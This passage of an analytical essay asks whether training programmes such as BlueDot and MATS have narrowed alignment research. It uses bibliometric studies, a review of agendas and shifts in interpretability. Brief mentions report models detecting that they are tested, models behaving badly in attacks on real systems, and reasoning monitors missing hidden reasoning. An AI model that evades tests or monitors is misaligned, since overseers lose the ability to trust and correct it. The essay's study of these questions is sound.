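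- *Weitzman diversity* adds up distances between topics and ignores their size, so the loss of a tiny but unusual topic can show up.
- *Rao–Stirling diversity* is the average distance between the topics of two papers drawn at random. A field split evenly between two topics scores 0.1 if they are 0.2 apart and 0.4 if they are 0.8 apart, although its effective number is 2 either way.

Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and more smoothly before it levelled off. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with different methods of finding AI papers and sorting topics, and with equal numbers of papers from each year. They found broadly the same pattern, with a decline at the end in some versions. This is mainly evidence that diversity stopped growing while the number of papers kept rising fast.

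Measured topic diversity rose just as deep learning was taking over, probably because many of the topics are uses of AI, such as medical scans or online advertising. If one method spreads to 20 uses, the range of topics grows while the range of methods shrinks. Counting alignment papers by subject could likewise miss a narrowing of methods.

Companies took part in about a tenth of the AI research on the server, roughly ten times their share in other subjects. In samples of equal size from papers after 2015, research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. More of it was about subjects such as recommendation systems and computing hardware, and less was about health and ethics.

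The evidence on individual organisations is weaker. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each published. Companies' research was narrower in most of the 18 versions of this analysis, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the narrowest, so prestige or access to resources may explain the narrowness as much as the profit motive does.

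An approach can also win partly by chance, because hardware built for another industry happens to suit it. Researchers had worked out many of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but they lacked the data and computing power to use them at scale. Chips designed for video games later turned out to suit neural networks. Deep learning's success then attracted investment, which paid for more data and better hardware and made the approach still more attractive.

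These data end before ChatGPT's release. *From inference to prediction* (2026) is more recent, but it measures how fast the use of methods is growing, not how diverse they are. Since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning and AI has grown faster than total output in all four broad areas of science it covers. The number using linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, has stagnated or grown more slowly than the total. Deep learning may have added variety at first in subjects where few people had used it, as economic reasoning did among judges.

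Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI research has since gathered around one design, the language model that predicts the next piece of text. They accept that shared tools and tests give a field momentum, but think these also narrow the search for alternatives. They do not measure this narrowing, and they favour rival designs themselves.

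### Benchmarks and the methods that faded

A benchmark consists of a problem, a standard set of data, a score and a public ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the practice to DARPA, an American defence research agency that had the money and authority to make shared tests the norm in AI. These tests helped move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning, so a funder's choice of how to judge results influenced which approach researchers pursued.

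Shared tests also made researchers agree more. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) sorted citations in natural language processing papers by purpose. Over time, researchers spent less effort defending their work against alternatives, and more of them used the same papers for methods and comparisons. The study connects this with shared evaluations and calls it a shift to "rapid discovery science", in which people stop arguing about foundations and build quickly on each other's results. Kuhn also thought fields benefit from this kind of agreement.

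*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports a 2024 observation by Bernard Koch and David Peterson that several families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward a few qualities, above all accuracy. Deep learning suits such benchmarks better than other methods do because it reliably scores higher when researchers add data and computing power. If only a record score leads to a prestigious publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

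A doctorate takes several years, so a shift this quick probably required many people trained in the older methods to change their approach. New students may have sped up the shift, but a new syllabus is very unlikely to have started it.

The older methods may have faded because deep learning was better. It has since solved problems that rival methods could not, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. Koch and Peterson's timeline can't show whether deep learning was better or the tests were biased toward it, because both would produce the same sudden decline. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, gives some reason to distrust the tests. It cites evidence that a method's rank often depends on which test set researchers choose. But small differences in rank can't account for an advantage as large and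 lasting as deep learning's.

The success of deep learning is also an argument for continuing to pursue unorthodox directions, since inadequate hardware held neural networks back for decades. A benchmark from the 1990s would have measured how well they worked on the machines of the time. Some alignment approaches may be in that position now, while others may simply not work, and researchers can't distinguish between the two using present-day scores.

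Alignment has fewer agreed tests, but the number is growing. Researchers can use evaluations to give clear scores to some kinds of work, such as reducing dangerous answers, but not to a theory of what an agent is. Even a student who has read equally about both can more easily show progress on reducing dangerous answers.

### AI tools and the range of topics

Scientists in other fields now use AI as a tool, and the personal rewards seem large. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a manuscript that *Nature* later accepted. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, from early machine learning to current systems, and used it to identify about 311,000.

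| | Researchers or papers using AI, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until a junior scientist leads a project | 1.37 years shorter |
| Range of topics in an equal batch of papers | 4.63% smaller |
| Citations among papers that build on the same work | 22% fewer |

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that places each paper in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how wide a region each batch covered. AI papers covered a narrower region than other papers in all six sciences, and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

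The papers that cited a given AI paper were slightly more varied than those that cited a given non-AI paper. But they cited each other less often, and some researchers did nearly the same work, apparently without knowing it. Hao and colleagues describe researchers who crowd around a few popular problems but take little notice of each other.

The availability of data was the best explanation found for the narrowing. Scientists use AI most where data are plentiful, while funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact were almost unrelated to AI use. Questions about origins, for which evidence is naturally scarce, may be neglected. In alignment, the equivalent would be researchers drifting towards questions they can test thousands of times on an available model.

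The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which may bring them closer together in the abstract space regardless of topic. Scientists who take up AI may also differ from other scientists in other ways, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their results for language models are preliminary.

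### Telling training apart from other causes

These records point to size, prestige, funding, shared tests, hardware and data as causes of concentration. The studies did not track curricula, so they can't rule out that training also contributed. But since fields narrow for other reasons, narrowing is only weak evidence that a common curriculum caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of fast-growing fields narrow anyway, and that a common curriculum raises this to 80% if it has any effect. Someone who is 50% confident that it has an effect should become only 57% confident after learning that the field has narrowed.

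Comparing people who entered a field at different times would give better evidence. If training causes the narrowing, people who entered under different conditions should keep working differently. A cause such as the field's size or funding should instead change everyone at the same time, including people who trained long before.

Chu and Evans made this kind of comparison in electrical engineering, the largest field in their data. They estimated how an author's citations depend on the field's current size and its size when the author first published. A tenfold increase in current size made a citation 6.4 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%, while a tenfold difference in size at entry added only 0.4 points. By this estimate, if the field has grown tenfold since a veteran started, that growth has raised the share of the veteran's citations going to top papers by 6.4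 points, and a newcomer's share is only 0.4 points higher still. The same authors also changed their habits over time, which a difference between generations can't explain.

The size of a field is only a rough proxy for how it trains people, and choosing what to cite is a smaller decision than choosing what to work on. A young engineer in 1970 may also have learned from a standard textbook. If so, both generations had uniform training, and the comparison would miss its effect. Still, any habits the veterans had formed in a smaller field did not protect them from the pressures of a larger one.

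A varied syllabus may not keep a field broad, since hiring can narrow it anyway, as it seems to have done in British economics. A course might give equal time to five approaches and leave its graduates equally interested in each. But if 60% of the posts are in one approach and 10% in each of the others, the effective number of approaches among graduates who find work is 2.5, not 5.

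## Evidence from alignment research itself

Nobody publishes a count of alignment jobs by approach, but a rough count of published work is available. Each year a small team of reviewers sorts technical AI safety research into agendas and lists papers and posts under each one. Their third review covers December 2024 to November 2025. Excluding its lists for whole companies, it gives counts for 74 agendas, totaling 772 entries. Some work appears under more than one agenda.

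### What the field publishes

The effective number of approaches across the 74 agendas is about 42. It is this high partly because the review divides the subject finely. Counting the 14 interpretability agendas as one approach lowers the number to about 12, and using only the review's seven broad families lowers it to 4.5.

| Family of agendas | Examples | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour without looking inside the model | Human feedback, AI control, unlearning | 222 | 29% |
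| Interpretability | Reverse engineering, lie detectors | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous abilities, red-teaming | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | Agent foundations, theories of how concepts form | 65 | 8% |
| Many agents or many groups of people | Cooperation between AI systems, plural values | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | Debate, weak models supervising strong ones | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | Systems with provable guarantees | 13 | 2% |

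Alignment researchers work on different things, but one year's count can't show whether the field has narrowed. That would require earlier counts in the same categories, and even then we would not know what the field would look like without a common curriculum.

The three largest families account for 79% of the entries, and BlueDot's present course covers all three. Agent foundations has no unit in the course and accounts for 10 entries, or 1.3%. The syllabus may have steered people towards the popular families, but BlueDot also chooses topics because many people work on them, so we would expect this match even if the syllabus had no influence.

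The reviewers admit that they mostly capture work on problems clear enough to write a paper about, although they try to include earlier and vaguer work. This makes theory look smaller than it is. They also tried to cover every agenda but kept only about 700 of the more than 2,000 links they collected, which probably makes small agendas look larger than they are. They spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader whose group appeared in the review pointed out that the titles of the group's three listed outputs were invented, apparently by a language model, though the links were correct.

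The number of papers on an agenda is also a poor guide to how many people work on it. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, but that agenda has only 18 entries, about 2% of the total. If another 1,000 people were spread over the other agendas in proportion to their entries, the effective number would be about 8 instead of 42. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the example shows that a field can look much more varied when measured by papers than by jobs.

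### Separate communities and separate meanings

Whether the field looks narrow also depends on where we draw its boundary. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by keywords. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, which concern matters such as fairness and accountability, and the rest used both.

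Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figures for each community are lower, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because both communities' totals include the collaborations between them. For example, 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them would give almost exactly these three percentages. If these authors had chosen partners without regard to community, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one community.

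According to Roytburg and Miller, 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. In the experiments on groups, partial separation helped when people could later combine what each group had found. The two communities may be too separate to do that, although researchers can read papers by people they have never worked with.

A common alignment curriculum probably didn't create this division, because the two communities grew out of different disciplines and disagree about which harms matter most. A curriculum that teaches newcomers only one tradition could help maintain it, however. The study has no data on authors' training, so it can't test this. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment theory appears.

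Even researchers who all say they work on "alignment" may have different aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three:

- *Task reliability*: the system does what its developers or users want.
- *Social judiciousness*: using the system does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- *Takeover avoidance*: the system does not pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people.

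These aims can conflict. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object, because the same work makes the model more competent and could help a misaligned one deceive its overseers. A field could therefore publish more alignment papers every year while fewer of them dealt with takeover. Counting topics would not reveal this if all the papers used the same word for their aim.

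### How MATS selects its fellows

MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. It describes three stages of selection. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest against set criteria. About 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. So mentors chose their own fellows, but only from people who had passed the central review.

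In the experimental research track, which was separate from the theory track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Machine learning engineering counted for half of the technical skills portion and mathematics for a fifth, so mathematics made up only 7% of the total score.

MATS also adjusted the research score for relevant experience, multiplying it by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants both had a research score of 80, the one with direct experience would get 40 points towards the total and the one with distant experience would get 24. The second would need a technical score 46 points higher to make up the difference.

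This rule is reasonable if the aim is to find people who can start work quickly. But in the study of scientists' deaths, newcomers from other fields brought many of the important new ideas, and the rule makes it harder for such newcomers to get in. It does not penalise an unorthodox direction as such, since an applicant whose experience matches an unusual stream gets full marks.

### What alumni surveys can show

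In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. About 78% of those who replied were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all those surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such research, to 90%, if all of them were.

Alumni rated other fellows and their mentors as the most valuable parts of the programme. One wrote that the main benefit was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". That could narrow the field if most mentors share a view of the problem, but it could also lead a few fellows to take up an unusual view that no one else had yet adopted from their mentor.

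There are signs of the second effect. One MATS alumnus founded Timaeus, which works on developmental interpretability, a topic on BlueDot's list of omissions. The founder thought something like this agenda would have appeared anyway, but MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Another alumnus organised two conferences on the mathematical theory behind the agenda and thought they would probably not have happened without MATS. But interest in mechanistic interpretability was also common among alumni who planned to continue in research, so the programme may have helped both a popular approach and an unorthodox one.

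A later survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, although skills were the most common single answer. None of the main answers concerned the choice of research topic, the outcome relevant to narrowing. The employment figures are also hard to interpret. Of the 106 respondents analysed, 95% are listed at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap heavily or the coding contains an error.

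The main problem, which better response rates would not solve, is that a fellow who arrived wanting to work on interpretability would give the same answers as one who took it up because of the fellowship. To tell them apart, MATS would need to know what applicants wanted to work on beforehand and what similar people did without a fellowship.

The mentors' rankings could provide that comparison. The last person to receive an offer from each mentor is probably much like the first person to miss out. With about 80 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in the share who later worked on the mentor's approach. One or two cohorts might be enough, if people who missed out replied to the survey as readily as fellows did.

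### The argument that easy problems have won

Some researchers are convinced that the field has narrowed. John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there (*The Field of AI Alignment*, 2024). He had hoped that the field would form a paradigm and make faster progress. He writes that it has partly formed one, but around problems that are easy to work on instead of those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

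Wentworth's main explanation is about who stays, not what people learn. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when its reports can't be trusted. She correctly sees that she has made no progress and leaves for another kind of work. Bob works on debate between models, produces some small results and gets more funding. He stays, although neither of them has necessarily chosen the better problem.

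An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a course sends 100 graduates to hard problems and 100 to easier ones. Each year, half of those on hard problems and 90% of those on easier ones continue. After three years, about 13 people remain on the hard problems and 73 on the easier ones, and the effective number has fallen from 2 to 1.3, even though the course divided its graduates evenly.

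Wentworth also describes a psychological cause. A newcomer who glimpses the hard part of a problem and sees no way to start may return to something easier without consciously deciding to. He also blames recruitment, because student groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, mostly recruit science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth thinks that progress on the core problems takes roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and that no short training can replace years of technical study.

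Two later reviews of the post disagree about its value. One reviewer argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems where progress is possible. The reviewer also says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and reads most of the post as a complaint that other researchers don't share his taste for physics-like theory. The 2024 alumni survey partly supports the point about backgrounds, since 60% of respondents had a postgraduate degree. But only 20% had a doctorate, and Wentworth doesn't consider a doctorate in machine learning equivalent to one in physics.

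The second reviewer found the account of recruitment and of avoiding hard problems insightful, but doubted that researchers must aim directly at the central problem, since people with good judgement can also do important work by following their curiosity. An organiser of ILIAD, an alignment theory conference that Wentworth praises, also objected to dismissing most of the field, and saw value in work on debate and on the internal features of models. Another theorist replied that such work may well be useful, but that one more researcher would now contribute more by working on theory, because so few people do.

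This last reply doesn't depend on whose work is worthless. As in Kitcher's model, a field can agree that the main approach is better and still gain by moving some people to another. Deciding whom to support is harder because, as a commenter on Wentworth's post points out, funders can't easily tell good work from bad if good work looks unclear for years. On Wentworth's account, Alice will lose her funding, but a funder who supported everyone who had no results yet would also pay for many projects that never produce any.

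### Ngo's second thoughts

Richard Ngo, who wrote the original syllabus, has since become one of the field's harshest critics. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped to build more capable AI while describing the work as safety research. Ngo no longer thinks people should try to grow the field as a whole, or trust its majority view of which research is useful.

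Learning from human feedback, which had its own week in Ngo's syllabus, is a central example. Paul Christiano and others defended it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. Ngo says the next step mostly never came, while the first helped turn language models into successful products. Raters preferred outputs from a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, to those from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Christiano disputes how much human feedback mattered, and thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue.

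If Ngo is right, part of the approach's growth came from companies being able to sell the results rather than from a shared reading list. The syllabus may still have given newcomers a reason to see the work as alignment research.

Ngo also describes how two sides of a debate framed the choices in the same way and overlooked one. Christiano argued for aligning AI built with known methods, while MIRI, as Ngo understands it, wanted to understand intelligence well enough to build an aligned system itself. Both sides treated understanding intelligence as a route to a new kind of AI and overlooked the possibility of using it to align ordinary neural networks. That possibility is why Ngo is now enthusiastic about agent foundations. This is narrowing through shared beliefs, but leading researchers on opposite sides shared the belief, so a syllabus that gave both sides equal time would have repeated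 the mistake.

Ngo has said elsewhere that he made a significant mistake by pushing so hard for the alignment field to adopt machine learning concepts. This bears more directly on the syllabus, since most of its readings assumed deep learning. But it is one person's judgement, made years later, and he does not estimate how many participants would otherwise have chosen different research approaches.

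A commenter on Ngo's post argues that Ngo blames incentives too much and underestimates how bad people are at strategy in general. For years MIRI planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. The commenter says that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying for that attempt. Supporting a minority group therefore preserves variety but doesn't ensure that the group has a good plan. Another researcher disagrees that mainstream work doesn't aim to solve the problem, and cites AI control and the monitoring of models' written reasoning as work that could prevent a catastrophe.

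### Insularity, and researchers who deny it

A field can contain several opinions that all come from the same circle of people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who share offices, funders and friends in a few places, mainly London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and who often publish on their own forums instead of in journals. The article argues that in this setting groupthink can be mistaken for truth and a few ideas can dominate.

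David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. The common answers were that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Academics in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. A shared curriculum could contribute to this if it teaches little besides the alignment literature.

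These habits also have advantages. The fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, while forum readers may respond within a day. People who know each other can start a project without long vetting. Transformer acknowledges these benefits and discloses that its main funder is one of the donors it describes.

Some researchers deny that the field was ever a monoculture. In an earlier online exchange, one writer argued that newcomers had to accept the premises of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to be taken seriously, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. A former OpenAI researcher answered that they had started working on AI safety before reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and knew of MIRI's approach but disliked it. Another commenter noted that many leading researchers knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views but accepted only parts of them.

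Both sides could be right, since established researchers may disagree with the standard texts while newcomers still have to know them. Most of the dissenters cited entered the field before the common course existed. The writer replied that such independent starts seemed rare, but admitted this was only an impression.

### Causes other than training

If alignment research is concentrated, there are at least five explanations that don't involve a curriculum. They would leave partly different traces.

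*Company hiring* is likely to concentrate people on work that companies can use. The estimate of more than 500 staff on post-training fits this well. Companies also influence what their employees publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process affected which projects people were willing to start, because they didn't want to spend months on a paper they might not be allowed to release.

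Concentrated funding is likely to make research follow the preferences of a few donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Much of the money for MATS and ARENA comes from a small circle of donors with similar views. One large funder can support many approaches, so its size alone doesn't show that it narrows the field. To tell whether it does, we would need to know which proposals it rejected.

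Access to models gives people a reason to join companies, since outsiders can't examine the internals of the most capable closed systems. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry for this reason, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. Models whose weights anyone can download have weakened this constraint, and interpretability researchers now use them for much of their work.

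Short timelines favour projects that finish soon. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that powerful AI arrives, making it too late to use new results. A one-year project then has an 80% chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project has an 11% chance. If both would be equally useful when finished in time, the short project is worth more than seven times as much. With a yearly chance of 5%, it is worth only 1.6 times as much. Researchers who come to expect powerful AI sooner may therefore abandon long theoretical programmes even if their opinion of the ideas hasn't changed.

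Real progress should attract people to the approaches that produce it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses scepticism about Christiano's later mathematical work because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks, and alignment will probably be similar. On this view, the popularity of experimental work reflects a sound inference from the history of AI. Critics can accept this history but doubt that it applies to systems much more capable than people, on which nobody can yet run experiments.

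Several of these causes reinforce each other. A company hires people for a problem it needs to solve soon and gives them the best models. They get more results, which attract trainees. Training probably adds to this, but the measurements so far can't show how much. The evidence that a curriculum is responsible would be stronger if graduates continued with an approach after companies, funders and leading researchers had turned away from it. Mechanistic interpretability may soon provide such a case.

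### Interpretability as a test case

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called mechanistic interpretability "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". At the end of 2022, BlueDot's syllabus had a separate week on it, and in 2024 it was popular with MATS alumni. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, considers the enthusiasm misguided and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in the field, gave a more ordinary explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

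Then the leading teams changed direction. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and judge its progress by experiments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said the change was influenced by Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested.

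A year later, Anthropic's own interpretability team also shifted from trying to fully explain networks towards work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A full explanation has proved difficult, and practical tools are needed more urgently. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. The company also needs to find out why its models have sometimes behaved badly, including in attacks on real computer systems.

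These reasons fit several of the rival causes: new evidence about what works, companies' immediate needs and a shorter horizon. They also show that senior researchers could change their minds about a popular approach without a syllabus changing first.

The change could increase or reduce variety, depending on how many researchers follow it. The 2025 review, which covers work up to the day before Google DeepMind's announcement, lists 33 entries for reverse engineering, 44 for sparse coding and 3 for pragmatic interpretability. Researchers use sparse coding to try to break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret. The effective number of agendas, across all 14 in interpretability, is 8.9. It would rise to 10.1 if half of the work on reverse engineering and sparse coding moved to the pragmatic agenda, but fall to 5.1 if all of it moved.

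Late in 2026, a dispute began over an assumption behind much of the older interpretability work. Early researchers had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many attributed this to superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers can't interpret the neurons directly and have to separate the concepts first, usually by training a second model called a sparse autoencoder.

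In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence. He and Chris Olah found the best-known example in 2019, a feature for cars that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata has never seen another such circuit and knows of no other published example. He now thinks no later part of the network recombines those signals, so nothing was hidden there.

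Cammarata also retrained the image network in which they had found it, making ordinary changes to its design but keeping the same size and data. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of neuron responses in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found that only 1.7% of neurons in an earlier language model were interpretable. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the difference doesn't mean that the earlier researchers missed something obvious.

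If Cammarata is right, this closely resembles the shared-reading case in the models of researchers who learn from each other. Many people drew the same conclusion from one example, and its spread to more readers added no evidence. Research continued, though, and one of the people who had found the example later corrected the interpretation. Researchers may have wasted a good deal of work in the six years between the article that made the example famous and the correction.

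This is not yet a confirmed case of premature convergence. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response, praises related work from Goodfire but notes that nobody outside the large companies knows whether it applies to their closed models.

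People in training have also begun to test the old assumption. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests single neurons on safety tasks. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone did the work as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so a fellowship at the company most associated with the older approach did not prevent Shone from questioning it. But by November 2026 the question had become fashionable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was especially interested in Cammarata's work.

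A method's popularity is also weak evidence that it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular techniques, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to find social emotions in a dead salmon. If trainees learn a technique without learning to test it on random networks, many separate projects can share the same error.

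The next few MATS cohorts could help show how much training sustains a research approach. If mentors offer fewer places in reverse engineering, applicants who formed their interests in earlier courses should keep applying, and competition for each place should rise. If applicants mostly follow jobs and prominent laboratories instead, applications should fall along with the places. MATS already asks applicants which streams they want, so it could make this comparison without a new survey.

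## Safeguards for unorthodox directions

Training can narrow a field through shared beliefs, a short list of known options, selection and personal contacts. Each safeguard proposed or tried works against only some of these causes. Nobody has used a comparison group to test any of the safeguards in alignment research. The direct evidence comes from one small incubator, the practice of one large fellowship and the recent decisions of funders.

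### Inside a course

Opposing readings counter shared beliefs only if they dispute something the course relies on. Liberal economists taught in the American judges' course, but mostly on subjects where their politics made no difference. A more useful opposing reading would challenge, for example, the assumption that deep learning will remain the dominant method, and would be written by someone who believes the objection. The main drawback is the time such readings take. The 2021 alignment syllabus had a little over twelve hours of required reading. A 45-minute reply in each of its seven weeks of reading would take up more than 40% of that time, while a one-hour reply to the most important assumption would take up about a twelfth.

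A published list of omissions, such as BlueDot's, introduces participants to approaches they might never have heard of. It takes almost no effort to make, but few participants open optional material. It is probably most useful to those who already suspect something is missing.

A course can give an omitted approach substantial reading time by offering it as an alternative module. BlueDot tried this in early 2023, when groups could study agent foundations instead of governance. Reynolds lists governance as the default, with about 80 minutes of reading, and agent foundations as the alternative, with about 100 minutes. A group that wanted to study agent foundations therefore had to agree to switch from the default and do more reading.

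Rotating modules would remove the default. Suppose a course has 600 participants a year and six neglected approaches to cover. If each group studies one of them, 100 people a year read about each approach, compared with the 20 or so who open a typical optional resource. A misleading reading would also reach only a sixth of the participants. If the organisers assigned the modules at random, they could later check whether people who had studied an approach were more likely to work on it. However, facilitators would have to lead discussions of unfamiliar material, and some participants would get a topic they don't care about.

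Revising the syllabus quickly lets dissenters correct what newcomers learn, as a fast-learning code does in March's model when socialization is slow. For example, Ngo replaced a reading after one participant objected. But organisers who quickly revise the syllabus to follow whatever is popular will only speed up narrowing. They need to give weight to a good objection even if only one person makes it, which takes expert judgement and staff time.

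### A separate course on conceptual alignment

The person who regretted BlueDot's removal of agent foundations proposed a separate course on conceptual alignment, meaning work on what the problem is and what a solution would have to look like. The course would be for people who had followed the subject for years or read about it seriously for a few months. It would have two sessions a week, one to discuss the readings and one for participants to try out their own ideas on each other. The proposer argued that another introductory course was little needed because progress in this area depends less on how many people work on it.

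Bernardi suggested asking three to five experts what mattered most in agent foundations before drafting a syllabus. The proposer agreed, and wanted to hear the experts' suggestions before showing them a draft, so that it would not anchor them. Having designers write down ideas before they see an example serves the same purpose.

A course like this would keep an omitted approach available without taking time from the main course. It would do little for newcomers who have never heard of the approach, because they wouldn't know to apply. It could also become a common curriculum for a smaller group. The proposer expected to borrow heavily from existing lists, including MIRI's research guide and Wentworth's training programme, so participants might learn the views of a different set of well-known researchers.

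### What MATS does about deference

Fellows learn from a mentor who has a definite view of the problem, and who may later write them a reference. In 2023 MATS described how it tries to stop them from adopting that view uncritically. It tells them to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should understand a mentor's view well enough to use it but still judge it for themselves. Several practices are meant to help:

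- *Varied views.* MATS chooses mentors with different research agendas, and its seminars include speakers who disagree with each other.
- *Written research plans.* One month into the in-person programme, each fellow explains which threat the project addresses and how the work would reduce it, and lists planned outputs and deadlines.
- *Mixed groups.* Fellows usually share an office with others in their research stream, but MATS tries to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups.
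- *Independent support.* Staff who do not evaluate the fellows help them with research strategy and with problems they would not take to a mentor.

These practices mainly work against shared beliefs, and mixing the streams also gives fellows contacts outside their mentor's circle. The only sign of an effect that MATS mentions is that several fellows switched mentors when their interests diverged. This shows that a fellow can leave an approach partway through, but not that research became more varied. MATS could get better evidence by comparing the threat in each fellow's written plan with the one the mentor considers most important, and repeating the comparison a year after the fellowship.

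Mixing could also backfire. In Derex and Boyd's game, some pairs abandoned their path when they saw that others were scoring higher. A fellow working on theory might likewise abandon it after living with people who produce experimental results every week.

These practices don't affect who gets in. MATS expected applicants to know the field as well as someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, and it advertised mainly through AI safety groups, the course and related forums. It defended the knowledge requirement as a way to keep out people who wanted to work on AI but cared little about safety. That is a reasonable aim, but as a result most fellows had read the common curriculum, or something close to it, before anyone encouraged them to question it.

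One commenter thought MATS was worrying about the wrong problem. MATS had listed naive opinions and excessive deference as a single concern, but the commenter argued that they are opposite problems. Newcomers often have naive opinions because they learn from equally inexperienced peers instead of from experts. The commenter reasoned that if the field is making progress, newcomers should have more and more people to defer to, at least at first. The commenter wanted mentors who were willing to teach and did not treat deference as bad.

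MATS argued that a field can fill up with overconfident beginners who repeat basic mistakes if nobody learns the experts' models, but can become locked into existing paradigms if everybody learns them and defers. So MATS selects people who can absorb a mentor's model and then encourages them to examine it.

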